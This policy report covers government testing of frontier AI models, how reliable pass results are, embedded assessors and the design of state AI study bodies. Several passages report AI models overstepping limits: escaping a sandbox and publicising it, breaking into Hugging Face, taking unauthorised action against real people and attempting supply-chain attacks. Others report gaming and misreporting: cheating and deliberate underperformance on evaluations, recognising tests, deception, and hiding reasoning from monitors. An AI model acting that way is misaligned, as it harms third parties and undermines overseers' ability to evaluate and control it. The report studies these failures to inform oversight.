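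Small samples make some comparisons unreliable. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos a month after the first test, and that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The first version had finished it three times. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone could produce a gap at least that wide about a quarter of the time. Ten failures also don't prove that a model can't do something, and a criminal could make more than ten attempts. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

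Testers also need to know why a model failed. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never properly reached the industrial part. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

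The successes need the same caution, because neither simulation had anyone defending the network and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group, some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show how much the models help criminals in less visible ways.

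Test results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year.

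### What happened after the tests

The table lists five government evaluations from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Tester | Main finding | Position when results came out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Already public | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Weaker on several tests that its developer hadn't reported | Already public | NIST |
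| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | First model to complete The Last Ones | Anthropic had already restricted access | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Apparently harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese models with public weights | Public for 31 days | NIST |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but behind leading American models | Weights due within 11 days | NIST |

In four of the five cases, the published results came too late to affect the developer's first decision about release. The exception was Kimi K3, which testers found trailed other models already in use. CAISI may have influenced American releases in private. NIST says its agreements support voluntary product improvements, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

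Governments can also respond in ways that don't require anyone to hold a model back. AISI used the Mythos results to urge organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep better logs. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies choose AI products.

*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House didn't even disclose what the hacking tests under the June executive order would measure. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the government reads the results. The director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it.

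The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres that already do secret work for the Defense Department check these assessments. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. The extra check would take time, a real drawback when the access period is 30 days, but it would give someone outside the NSA a chance to catch a mistake.

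### Why a pass can mislead

A model can pass a test because the testers failed to draw out what it could do, or because it did less than its best. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when testers told them to, although by late 2025 it had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously. A model can underperform more easily if it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

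Cheating can inflate scores, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Software bugs can lower scores by stopping a capable model from finishing. AISI therefore increasingly reads transcripts of what a model did instead of relying on the pass rate alone.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning, and that other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading it. As a result, a tester who sees a harmless answer may know less than before about how the model reached it.

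A pass can also go out of date when the developer updates the model or a customer adds new tools. In late 2024, the best software that outside developers had built around models raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. AISI has also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, though experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. If a model's weights are public, users who run it themselves can get round its safeguards, however well the safeguards did in the test.

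A test shortly before public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during development. Early versions of Mythos took unauthorised actions inside Anthropic, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In one case the model escaped from a restricted environment and then publicised its success on public websites. OpenAI's models got round limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

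Testing can cause harm. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident, changed its security, and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). A government that gives an agency deep access to dangerous models therefore also has to pay for secure test facilities.

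### What a pass and a fail are worth

In the earlier example, 2% of models are dangerous, and the test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 939 pass, and eight of these are dangerous. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.85%. Of the 61 models that fail, 12 are dangerous, or about one in five.

In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous models, *s* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, the chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is

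*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If a system fails the test, the probability that it is dangerous is *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*], where *p* is the probability of danger estimated before the test, *s* is the probability that a dangerous system fails, and *f* is the probability that a safe system fails. The same test result can therefore imply very different probabilities of danger, depending on how much reason the tester had to worry beforehand.

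| Chance of danger before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.85% | 20% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 75% |

The last row might describe a model far more capable than anything before it. Even after a pass, such a model would have almost a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, which few officials would accept for an irreversible release. A pass is weaker evidence of safety when elicitation is poor. If a small budget cut the share of dangerous models that the test caught from 60% to 30%, a pass would lower a 2% risk only to about 1.5%.

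Most of the 61 flagged models are safe, but testing them all again could do more harm than good. Suppose a more thorough test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The government would then hold back about 13 models instead of 61, and about four-fifths of those 13 would be dangerous. But the second test would also clear 1.2 dangerous models on average. With the invented costs used earlier, those models would cause $60bn of harm, while letting more models go ahead would save only about $48bn. Even if the second test were free, it would be worthwhile only if it caught more than about 92% of the dangerous models it examined.

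Retesting only the models that failed would not catch the eight dangerous models that passed. Giving all 939 passing models a second test, as accurate as the first but with errors unrelated to it, would catch about five of the eight. The chance that a model which passed both tests was dangerous would fall to 0.36%. The second test would also wrongly flag about 47 more safe models, so a government short of testers might retest only the most capable of the models that passed.

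The value of a second test depends on its errors being unrelated to those of the first. If a model recognises both tests and behaves well in each, passing the second adds almost no information. The second stage should therefore use a different method, such as a much larger token budget, human specialists, or a review of how the model has behaved inside the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

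The failure was in what the model tended to do, and a test of its hacking ability might not have revealed it. On 28 September, the day of the Reuters report, AISI published a related finding about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch because of a test result, even when no law requires it to. OpenAI had a standard that a model could fail, and managers willing to apply it. The delay was also fairly short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

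It is weaker evidence that companies can be trusted to do this regularly, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to disclose. The company may have had other reasons to be cautious, since public alarm about AI was high and the White House meeting on the voluntary accord was a day away.

Another developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it released the model in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it kept them private during two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. It then published them. Two weeks is a short time to evaluate a model that can't be recalled once its weights are public, but it was better than publishing them on the first day.

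### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through a developer's interface. They can see how the model answers, but not what the company's own AI agents are doing, whether anyone reviews the alarms those agents set off, or how staff responded to earlier incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors the same kind of access that employees have, usually in the developer's offices.

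METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

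The Anthropic trial is good evidence that an outsider can find important faults quickly, since one person did so in three weeks. The OpenAI investigation shows how much such work depends on the terms of access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that a company give its reasons when it refuses a request. Because internal systems keep changing, they want assessment to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding that was merely embarrassing.

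Developers have reasonable worries about trade secrets, lawsuits and the staff time that assessors take up. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the assessors, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before working for a competitor. Having assessors work on site can even be safer, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material elsewhere.

Both companies have since gone beyond these trials. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

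Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power plants, banks and meat-processing plants. In the United States they do so under federal law, so a plant or bank can't send them away after a bad report. The AI assessors are there at the companies' invitation. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to take serious problems to the company's board and, if that fails, to a government body. Going to a government body would matter most if the company disagreed with the assessors and wanted to release the model anyway, but unless the law gave that body the power to intervene, it could do little more than ask the company to wait.

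## Setting up a study of AI risk

Even a well-run test of a model leaves out much of what a legislature needs to know before it writes a law. A study can supply some of the rest if its commissioners carefully choose its question, host, members, budget, powers and deadline. American states have proposed or set up dozens of study bodies since 2023, so drafters have many designs to draw on, though a few are best avoided.

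### What a study can find that a model test can't

AISI's tests showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but a governor still wouldn't know how many of the state's hospitals and water utilities fit that description. Someone has to survey them to find out what software they run and how long they would take to recover from an attack, which can be done without access to a model.

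Studies can also find gaps in the law. Social workers told a Kentucky task force that therapy chatbots have no licence and don't follow the confidentiality and mandatory reporting rules that bind human therapists (Mays Bledsoe and Bray, 2025, *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). A test could show how often such a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but finding out whether a licensing board could act on it requires reading the statutes.

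Tests of AI systems also can't measure some of AI's drawbacks, such as data centres' demand for electricity. A representative of two Kentucky electricity companies told the same task force that possible new projects could need about 8.5 gigawatts, and that data centres made up two-thirds of the capacity requests. Researchers can also use a study to ask people what they want, such as how long they would wait for a safer product.

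### Choosing the question

Of the 16 bills in the Kansas Health Institute table, four had become law by 13 February 2026, six were pending and six had failed. Some of the failed proposals still went ahead in another form. Kentucky's legislative leaders set up a task force even though the resolution for it had failed, Virginia incorporated its proposal into another bill that became law, and Mississippi passed one of two very similar bills.

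None of the bills grants power to make or enforce rules, and by a rough count they name much the same subjects.

| Subject named in the charge | Bills, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Government's own use of AI | 12 |
| Privacy, civil rights or consumer protection | 12 |
| Jobs or workforce skills | 11 |
| Frameworks for testing AI | 2 |
| Catastrophic risk or frontier models | 0 |

Both bills that mention testing frameworks are from Mississippi. Guam's task force is charged with considering public safety and cybersecurity, so it could look at dangerous models, but it isn't required to. MultiState's *States Studying AI*, which describes activity in 28 states, mostly from 2023 and 2024, shows the same focus on government services, jobs and consumers.

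In *Second Substitute Senate Bill 5838* (2024), the Washington State Legislature commissioned a study that had to consider a testing requirement. The bill required a task force to propose guidelines under which high-risk AI systems would undergo internal and external security testing before public release. It describes high-risk uses as those that may harm safety or fundamental rights, so a program that screens job applicants could qualify as easily as a frontier model.

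States have good reason to focus their AI studies on their own services. They run schools and benefit offices, know little about how companies train frontier models, and can learn about that from the California report or the *International AI Safety Report*. A narrow mandate becomes a problem when a politician answers a question about catastrophic risk by pointing to the state's AI task force, which may never have been asked to study it.

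A charge can also be too vague to guide anyone. Kentucky's task force had to "identify needs, collect data, develop artificial intelligence solutions" and foster innovation, among other things. This charge didn't include a question, so no finding could show that the task force had failed to answer one. A more useful charge might be to find out which of the state's public water systems a criminal using current AI could shut down, what repairs would cost, and which agency could order them. A legislator could act on each of those answers.

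### Host and members

The host supplies staff, calls meetings and often controls the first draft of the report. Washington, Guam and Alaska chose very different arrangements. Washington's details in the table come from the 2024 bill, except for the final number of members.

| | Washington | Guam | Alaska (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Attorney general's office | Legislature and executive jointly | Legislature |
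| Members | 19 (13 in the bill) | 11 voting members | 7 legislators |
| Chair | Not specified | Senator who chairs the technology committee | A House member |
| Reports | December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026 | Five or more, timed from the first meeting | One by 31 January 2026, with optional interim reports |
| End date | 30 June 2027 | 24 months after the first meeting, unless extended by law | 2 February 2026 |

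Washington's attorney general had asked for the bill. An attorney general's office has lawyers who know where existing law falls short, and it will often enforce a new law. It may also favour remedies that it could enforce itself. The bill let the attorney general fill nine of the 13 seats, including those for business, labour, the police and groups vulnerable to biased algorithms. Legislative leaders chose the other four members, one from each of the two largest parties in each chamber.

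The Washington task force could also set up subcommittees, and the bill listed eight subject areas for them. Each subcommittee had to include someone with industry expertise and someone from an advocacy organisation. This brings in people who know about hospitals or schools without making the main committee much larger. But a small staff then has to combine the work of many separate groups into one report.

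Guam made a senator the chair and the government's chief technology officer the vice-chair. The senator can introduce a bill based on the findings, and the technology officer can warn early if an agency couldn't carry it out. The governor and the speaker each choose one member from the private sector. A federal representative may take part without a vote.

Alaska's task force would have consisted entirely of legislators, three from the Senate and four from the House. One advantage of this design is that the members know which proposals could pass and can't easily disown a report they wrote themselves. Another is that no company or campaign group gets a vote. But the members might not understand the technology, and they would have to rely on whoever came to testify.

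Other bills deal with this problem by letting some members vote and others only advise. In Mississippi, legislators and state officials vote, while experts from business, education and health care advise. West Virginia gives votes to officials and industry representatives but not to its two legislators. Mississippi's arrangement probably makes it easier to turn a report into a bill, while West Virginia's probably makes it easier for members to recommend something unpopular.

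A drafter who worries about interference can also limit the host office's role. Three New Jersey bills would place study bodies "in, but not of" a state office, which would house them and perhaps provide some administrative help but have no control over their findings.

### How testimony becomes a weak recommendation

Kentucky's task force brought together state and local officials, universities and legislators, and met six times between June and November 2025. Its witnesses included the state Chamber of Commerce, a retail trade group, the technology trade group NetChoice, electricity companies, social workers and academics. Mays Bledsoe and Bray list no company that develops frontier models among the witnesses.

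The two chairs described the findings and recommendations as "restatements of compelling testimony". A university doctor had told members that the best thing they could do was help the university get data, and the report recommends policies to promote shared use of Medicaid data. At the last meeting, a company presented its AI security platform for governments. The task force approved sending its findings and recommendations to the legislature's leaders the same day.

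The report makes ten recommendations, which it advises the legislature to "explore". Seven are to "consider" something. Another is to create a new AI work group, with duties that closely follow the task force's own. The recommendations on data centres identify real issues, including water, power and where companies should build, but leave the legislature to decide what the rules should be.

A varied membership can make this worse. If a recommendation needs the support of a retailer, a trade union, a police chief and members of two parties, the easiest wording to agree on is usually the weakest. Mississippi requires only a majority of the members present, so a few objectors can't stop a recommendation. A drafter can also let members who disagree publish their own version, as judges do. Readers then learn what the members disagreed about, which may be more useful than wording that everyone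 could accept.

### Money and access to information

Washington's bill made its task force conditional on funding from the legislature. It also let the attorney general's office hire consultants for research and data analysis, and allowed payments to members who would otherwise struggle to take part. Maryland's workgroup cannot pay its members, and a failed Texas bill would not even have covered members' expenses. Unpaid service is much harder for a nurse or a shopkeeper than for a lobbyist who is paid by an employer to attend.

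Funding a study group's research matters more than paying its members. A study of exposed water systems needs people to survey them, and a study of legal gaps needs lawyers for several months. Without money for this work, the group can do little except hold hearings, and its findings will depend on who attends them.

None of the 16 descriptions in the Kansas Health Institute table mentions a power to make companies produce documents. The Texas bill had the strongest duty to provide information. It would have required state agencies to list their automated decision systems and send the lists to the council. This would have worked well for a study of government use, since the agencies hold the relevant facts, but it would have revealed almost nothing about frontier models the state government had not bought.

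American legislatures can generally summon witnesses and demand papers, but a new task force doesn't automatically inherit that power, even if all its members are legislators, so the text creating it should grant the power. An attorney general can often demand documents when investigating a suspected breach of consumer law, but Washington's bill did not give its task force any such power. If it had, companies might have treated every question as the start of a prosecution and answered through their lawyers.

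Washington's task force had to publish meeting summaries within 30 days, which helps the public follow the work but makes companies reluctant to discuss unfixed security flaws. A drafter can require public meetings by default and allow closed sessions for trade secrets and security. The final report should then list what the group asked for and which companies refused, because refusals can help a legislature decide whether it needs a disclosure law.

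### Reports, deadlines and replies

Guam's law has the most detailed timetable. The task force must submit progress reports 4, 8 and 16 months after its first meeting, a preliminary regulatory framework after 12 months, and a final report with a recommended framework between months 18 and 20. It dissolves after 24 months unless the legislature extends it. The task force must request any extension between months 20 and 22 and explain in writing how it would use the extra time.

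The 12-month draft is the best feature of this design because it lets companies, agencies and campaigners object to something specific while the members still have at least six months to revise it. The legislature also has a text to start from in an emergency. Writing so many reports takes time away from research, so a body with two or three staff might do better with one draft and one final report.

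Counting deadlines from the first meeting also avoids what happened in Alaska, where the proposed task force's end date passed before the legislature had created it. But a body could then avoid its deadlines by never meeting, so a sensible clause would also set a deadline for the first meeting. Mississippi requires one within 15 days of the law taking effect, and West Virginia within 120 days. Delays before the first meeting can be long. According to MultiState, Colorado established a task force on facial recognition in 2022, and it first met in May 2023.

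Deadlines should also suit the legislature's calendar. Kentucky's report was due in November 2025, shortly before the 2026 session. If a report arrives just after a session ends, legislators may have to wait most of a year to vote on its recommendations. A study can be very short if its question is narrow enough. Oklahoma's governor created an AI task force in late September 2023 and wanted its report on the government's use of AI by the end of December.

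The bills are weakest on what happens after the report. Most name a recipient, usually the governor, the legislature or both. West Virginia's task force must also present its report to a joint committee, and a New Jersey body would have to identify any bills it wanted the legislature to adopt. None of the 16 entries requires a recipient to reply. Washington's 2024 bill doesn't either, so its governor and legislature could respond to the recommendations as they chose.

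Requiring a government to respond to a study's recommendations adds little work. The British government is expected to answer reports from parliamentary select committees within about two months. A state could require its governor to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, within 90 days. The governor could still reject all of them.

### How quickly findings go out of date

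METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

During a study, the length of tasks that AI models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*), where *T* is the length of the study and *d* is the doubling time. An 18-month study spans five doublings, a factor of 32, and a two-year study spans 6.7, a factor of about 100. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach about 860 hours after 18 months, or more than five months of one person's full-time work.

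The trend might not continue. METR's figure rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, an average doubling time of 4.2 months. However, the newer tasks are harder, and the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The next table also uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks, which were first eight months and then 4.7 months.

| Length of study | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
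|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 months | 32 | 14 | 5 |
| 24 months | 100 | 34 | 8 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, models could complete tasks eight times as long by the end of a two-year study. The danger doesn't necessarily grow as much, because some harms depend on physical materials or stolen passwords, which the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't provide, and defenders can use better models too.

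Findings about what models can do go out of date first. A report might conclude, for example, that an attack on a hospital still needs an experienced hacker, or that a chatbot can't manage a company's accounts without help. The same problem affects estimates of which jobs AI can replace and any recommended rule that depends on a capability limit, such as an exemption for models that can't work alone for a full day.

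Other findings last much longer. A hospital that runs 15-year-old software will probably still be running it when the report comes out. A gap in a licensing statute remains until the legislature closes it. The division of authority between a health department and an attorney general won't change because a new model appears. Public opinion is less stable, since a serious incident can change it in a week, but it doesn't follow the trend METR measures.

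Research into model capabilities should therefore come at the end of a study. If an 18-month study examines models in its third month, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length will have grown by a factor of 18 when the report appears. If the study examines models three months before publication, the factor is less than 2. The legal research and the survey of infrastructure can come first.

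Evidence continues to age after a report is published. If the resulting law takes effect a year later, models may be able to complete tasks ten times as long as those the report described. A pending Illinois bill would require an update to the state task force's 2024 report by the end of 2026, but two years is too long between updates on capabilities. The authors can also make conditional recommendations, which don't require them to guess when a capability will arrive. For example, they can recommend requiring hospitals to separate their medical devices from the internet once a model has broken into a comparable network in a test.

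### New York's standing centre

Unlike a temporary task force, a permanent institution can keep its findings current. In 2023 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed a bill for a temporary commission on AI, along with many other proposed study commissions. On 10 November 2026 she launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will study and test AI.

The centre is based at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), it began with a $30m gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and a $25m capital investment from SUNY. That January announcement emphasised trustworthy AI, particularly in public services, but by November the emphasis had shifted to independent tests of the most advanced models.

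More than 80 scientists from across the state will take part, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the interim directors. The scientists will stay at their own institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. Their subjects will include hardware security, biosecurity, mathematical proofs that a system behaves correctly, and the behaviour of AI agents.

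This arrangement lets the centre draw on far more expertise than a new office could hire, though it probably also means many of the scientists will work there part-time. If the centre spread the $30m gift evenly over five years, it would have $6m a year, or $75,000 for each of 80 scientists. That wouldn't pay a senior researcher's salary, let alone compete with an AI company's offer. But the state has also promised operating support, and the universities already employ most of these scientists.

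Computing power is less of a problem. The centre can use Empire AI, a $500m public-private computing project for New York's universities. Secunda chairs the project's board. The centre's researchers can download models with public weights and run them there without permission. They can test other models only after release, through the interfaces customers use.

Testing unreleased models is harder. The plans New York has published don't guarantee the centre access to these models or give it the power to delay or stop a release. The centre may be able to negotiate agreements like CAISI's, but a company that already gives its models to a federal tester might not want to repeat the process for a state. Wing has said researchers need new techniques to detect when swarms of autonomous agents are about to cause harm, and a university centre can develop those techniques without early access to models.

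From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers covered by the act to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Hochul's office hopes that the centre's researchers will scrutinise the frameworks, according to a Politico story quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). An outside expert could notice, for example, that a company promises to test for a danger but does not say what result would lead it to withhold a model.

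The centre could publish that criticism, but the company wouldn't have to act on it. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would go further. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models. If it passed, the centre's research on testing methods could help the state decide which auditors to license.

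## How often studies lead to binding rules: evidence from other fields

AI task forces are too recent for anyone to know how often their reports lead to law. Commissions on national security, cybersecurity and law reform have longer records, and several researchers have counted how many of their recommendations governments adopted. Others have run experiments on whether officials act on research they receive.

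### What it means to use a study

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). In the one she called enlightenment, ideas from many studies slowly change how officials understand a problem, and the officials can't name the study that persuaded them. Weiss thought this was more common than the use most people have in mind, in which a government commissions research to supply a fact it needs for a decision. She thought that required an unusual combination of circumstances. She also described tactical use, in which a government points to research in progress as its reason for not acting yet.

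*The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), by the British political scientist Christina Boswell, examines how governments use research to justify themselves, drawing on immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Union. An agency can gain authority by having researchers on its staff, whatever they find. Officials can also cite research to support a policy they have already chosen.

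Counting adopted recommendations captures these uses poorly. A report counts as a success even if ministers commissioned it to support a law they had already decided to pass, while one that persuades people slowly may count as a failure. In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan American panel, recommended a gradual withdrawal of troops from Iraq. President Bush rejected the panel's main proposals, but Barack Obama adopted them and followed them as president, according to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011). Obama took office more than two years after the report, and many counts would have ended by then.

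Citing a commission may not help a government persuade the public. *Biden's Supreme Court commission probably won't sway public opinion*, an article in The Conversation, describes a survey experiment on police reform. Some respondents read that President Obama had announced a policy on a task force's recommendation, and others read that he had adopted it on his own. Those who read about the task force were no more supportive of his handling of the issue than the others.

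### American national security commissions

The most careful count comes from *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, by Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University. Tama examined all 51 commissions that reported on American national security between 1981 and 2006, including only temporary advisory panels with at least one private citizen as a member. He counted a recommendation as adopted if the government accepted it, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly former commissioners, their staff and government officials, and asked them to rate each commission's impact from one to five.

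Tama's book chapter *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011) tested whether commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis, came from the executive branch or had a narrow task, and found support for all three predictions. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, reports his averages: panels that the executive branch set up after a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, while panels without a crisis had about 31% fully adopted. Part of this gap could come from different definitions, because the memo uses "implemented" for the first figure and "fully adopted" for the second.

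Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal. Political scientists often explain its effect with John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that either a crisis or a persistent advocate can open one. Tama argues that a crisis makes existing arrangements unpopular without settling what should replace them. A unanimous report from a respected, bipartisan panel gives politicians something to agree on. Presidents can appoint such a panel faster than Congress can, so a presidential panel is more likely to report before the window closes.

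Some of these panels began as attempts to deflect blame. In 2004, after American inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President Bush appointed a commission on intelligence, mainly to relieve political pressure before an election. It made 74 proposals, and Bush had a White House adviser press the agencies to carry them out. Within a year the FBI had a new national security branch, which its director had opposed. A senior FBI official told Tama that the reorganisation happened because the commission had prompted Bush to act. The official had little reason to overstate the commission's influence, since the bureau hadn't wanted the change. In a later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama adds that presidents can use commissions to gain power over their own agencies.

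A crisis doesn't guarantee reform, though. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission. The commission blamed white institutions for conditions in black neighbourhoods, in a report that sold more than two million copies but led to no significant change in policy.

Other researchers have reached gloomier conclusions. Amy Zegart reviewed 12 reports on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found that the government had done little of what they recommended. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a published discussion of his book, Tama gives two reasons for the difference. Zegart asked whether the government had carried out a recommendation, while he asked only whether the government had adopted it. She also studied a decade in which few crises put pressure on the intelligence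 agencies.

Tama's impact ratings are less reliable than his count of adopted recommendations. Loch Johnson, another contributor to the discussion, points out that a commission on terrorism scored 3.08 even though the government had adopted none of its main recommendations a year and a half later. A commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with several lasting changes inside the agencies. He had worked for the intelligence commission, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but he also notes that some ratings are based on as few as two interviews.

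### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. Its March 2020 report made 82 recommendations. A successor group at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies has tracked them every year, most recently in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025). A recommendation counts as implemented if it led to a law, an executive order or "other definitive action". "Nearing implementation" includes recommendations that the government has partly carried out.

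| Year | Implemented | Nearing implementation | On track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13% | 44% |
| 2022 | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| 2023 | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% | 12% |
| 2025 | 35% | 34% | 17% |

In 2025, the number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29. The Trump administration had announced the closure of a centre that combined intelligence on cyber threats, and had cut staff and money elsewhere. A count that stopped after two years, as Tama's did, would have missed this reversal.

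People connected with the commission have also given very different figures for its success. Ma and Montgomery wrote in a March 2025 blog post that the government had adopted 80% of the original recommendations, according to Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025). That matches the 2024 count only if "adopted" includes recommendations nearing implementation. In October, FDD's memo said three-quarters "have been implemented", while the annual report put the figure at 35% that same month.

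The annual report also covers 34 recommendations from later papers, for a total of 116. It says that more than three-quarters of these are implemented or nearing implementation, but its counts for the two groups, 42 and 37, add up to 68% of the total.

Montgomery ran the original commission and so has an interest in its reputation, but he and Ma still reported a sharp fall in their own measure. Anyone who quotes a rate from this commission should say which column it comes from.

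### British law reform and public inquiries

The Law Commission of England and Wales is a permanent body with about 83 staff that recommends changes to the law. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the Commission published 262 law reform reports between 1965 and March 2026. Governments have implemented or are implementing 171 of them (65%), in whole or in part, and have rejected 31 (12%). Most of the rest are waiting for a response or for legislation.

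This is well above Tama's averages, but it counts whole reports rather than individual recommendations. The commission's 2025 report on wills made more than 30 recommendations, and a statute that enacted only a few of them would add the report to the 171.

The commission also chooses subjects on which reform is feasible. For its latest programme it picked ten projects from nearly 200 suggested topics, after considering how suitable each was. Government departments sponsor the projects and often help to pay for them. Since 2009, 12 of its bills have gone through a special parliamentary procedure for uncontroversial bills, generally those that the front benches of all parties support in principle. A law requiring tests of frontier models would probably not qualify for this procedure.

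Even uncontroversial reforms can take years. In 2016 the commission recommended protection for customers of Christmas savings clubs and similar schemes, and the new rules took effect in January 2026. After a ten-year delay, a finding about what AI models can do would be much more out of date than a recommendation about savings clubs.

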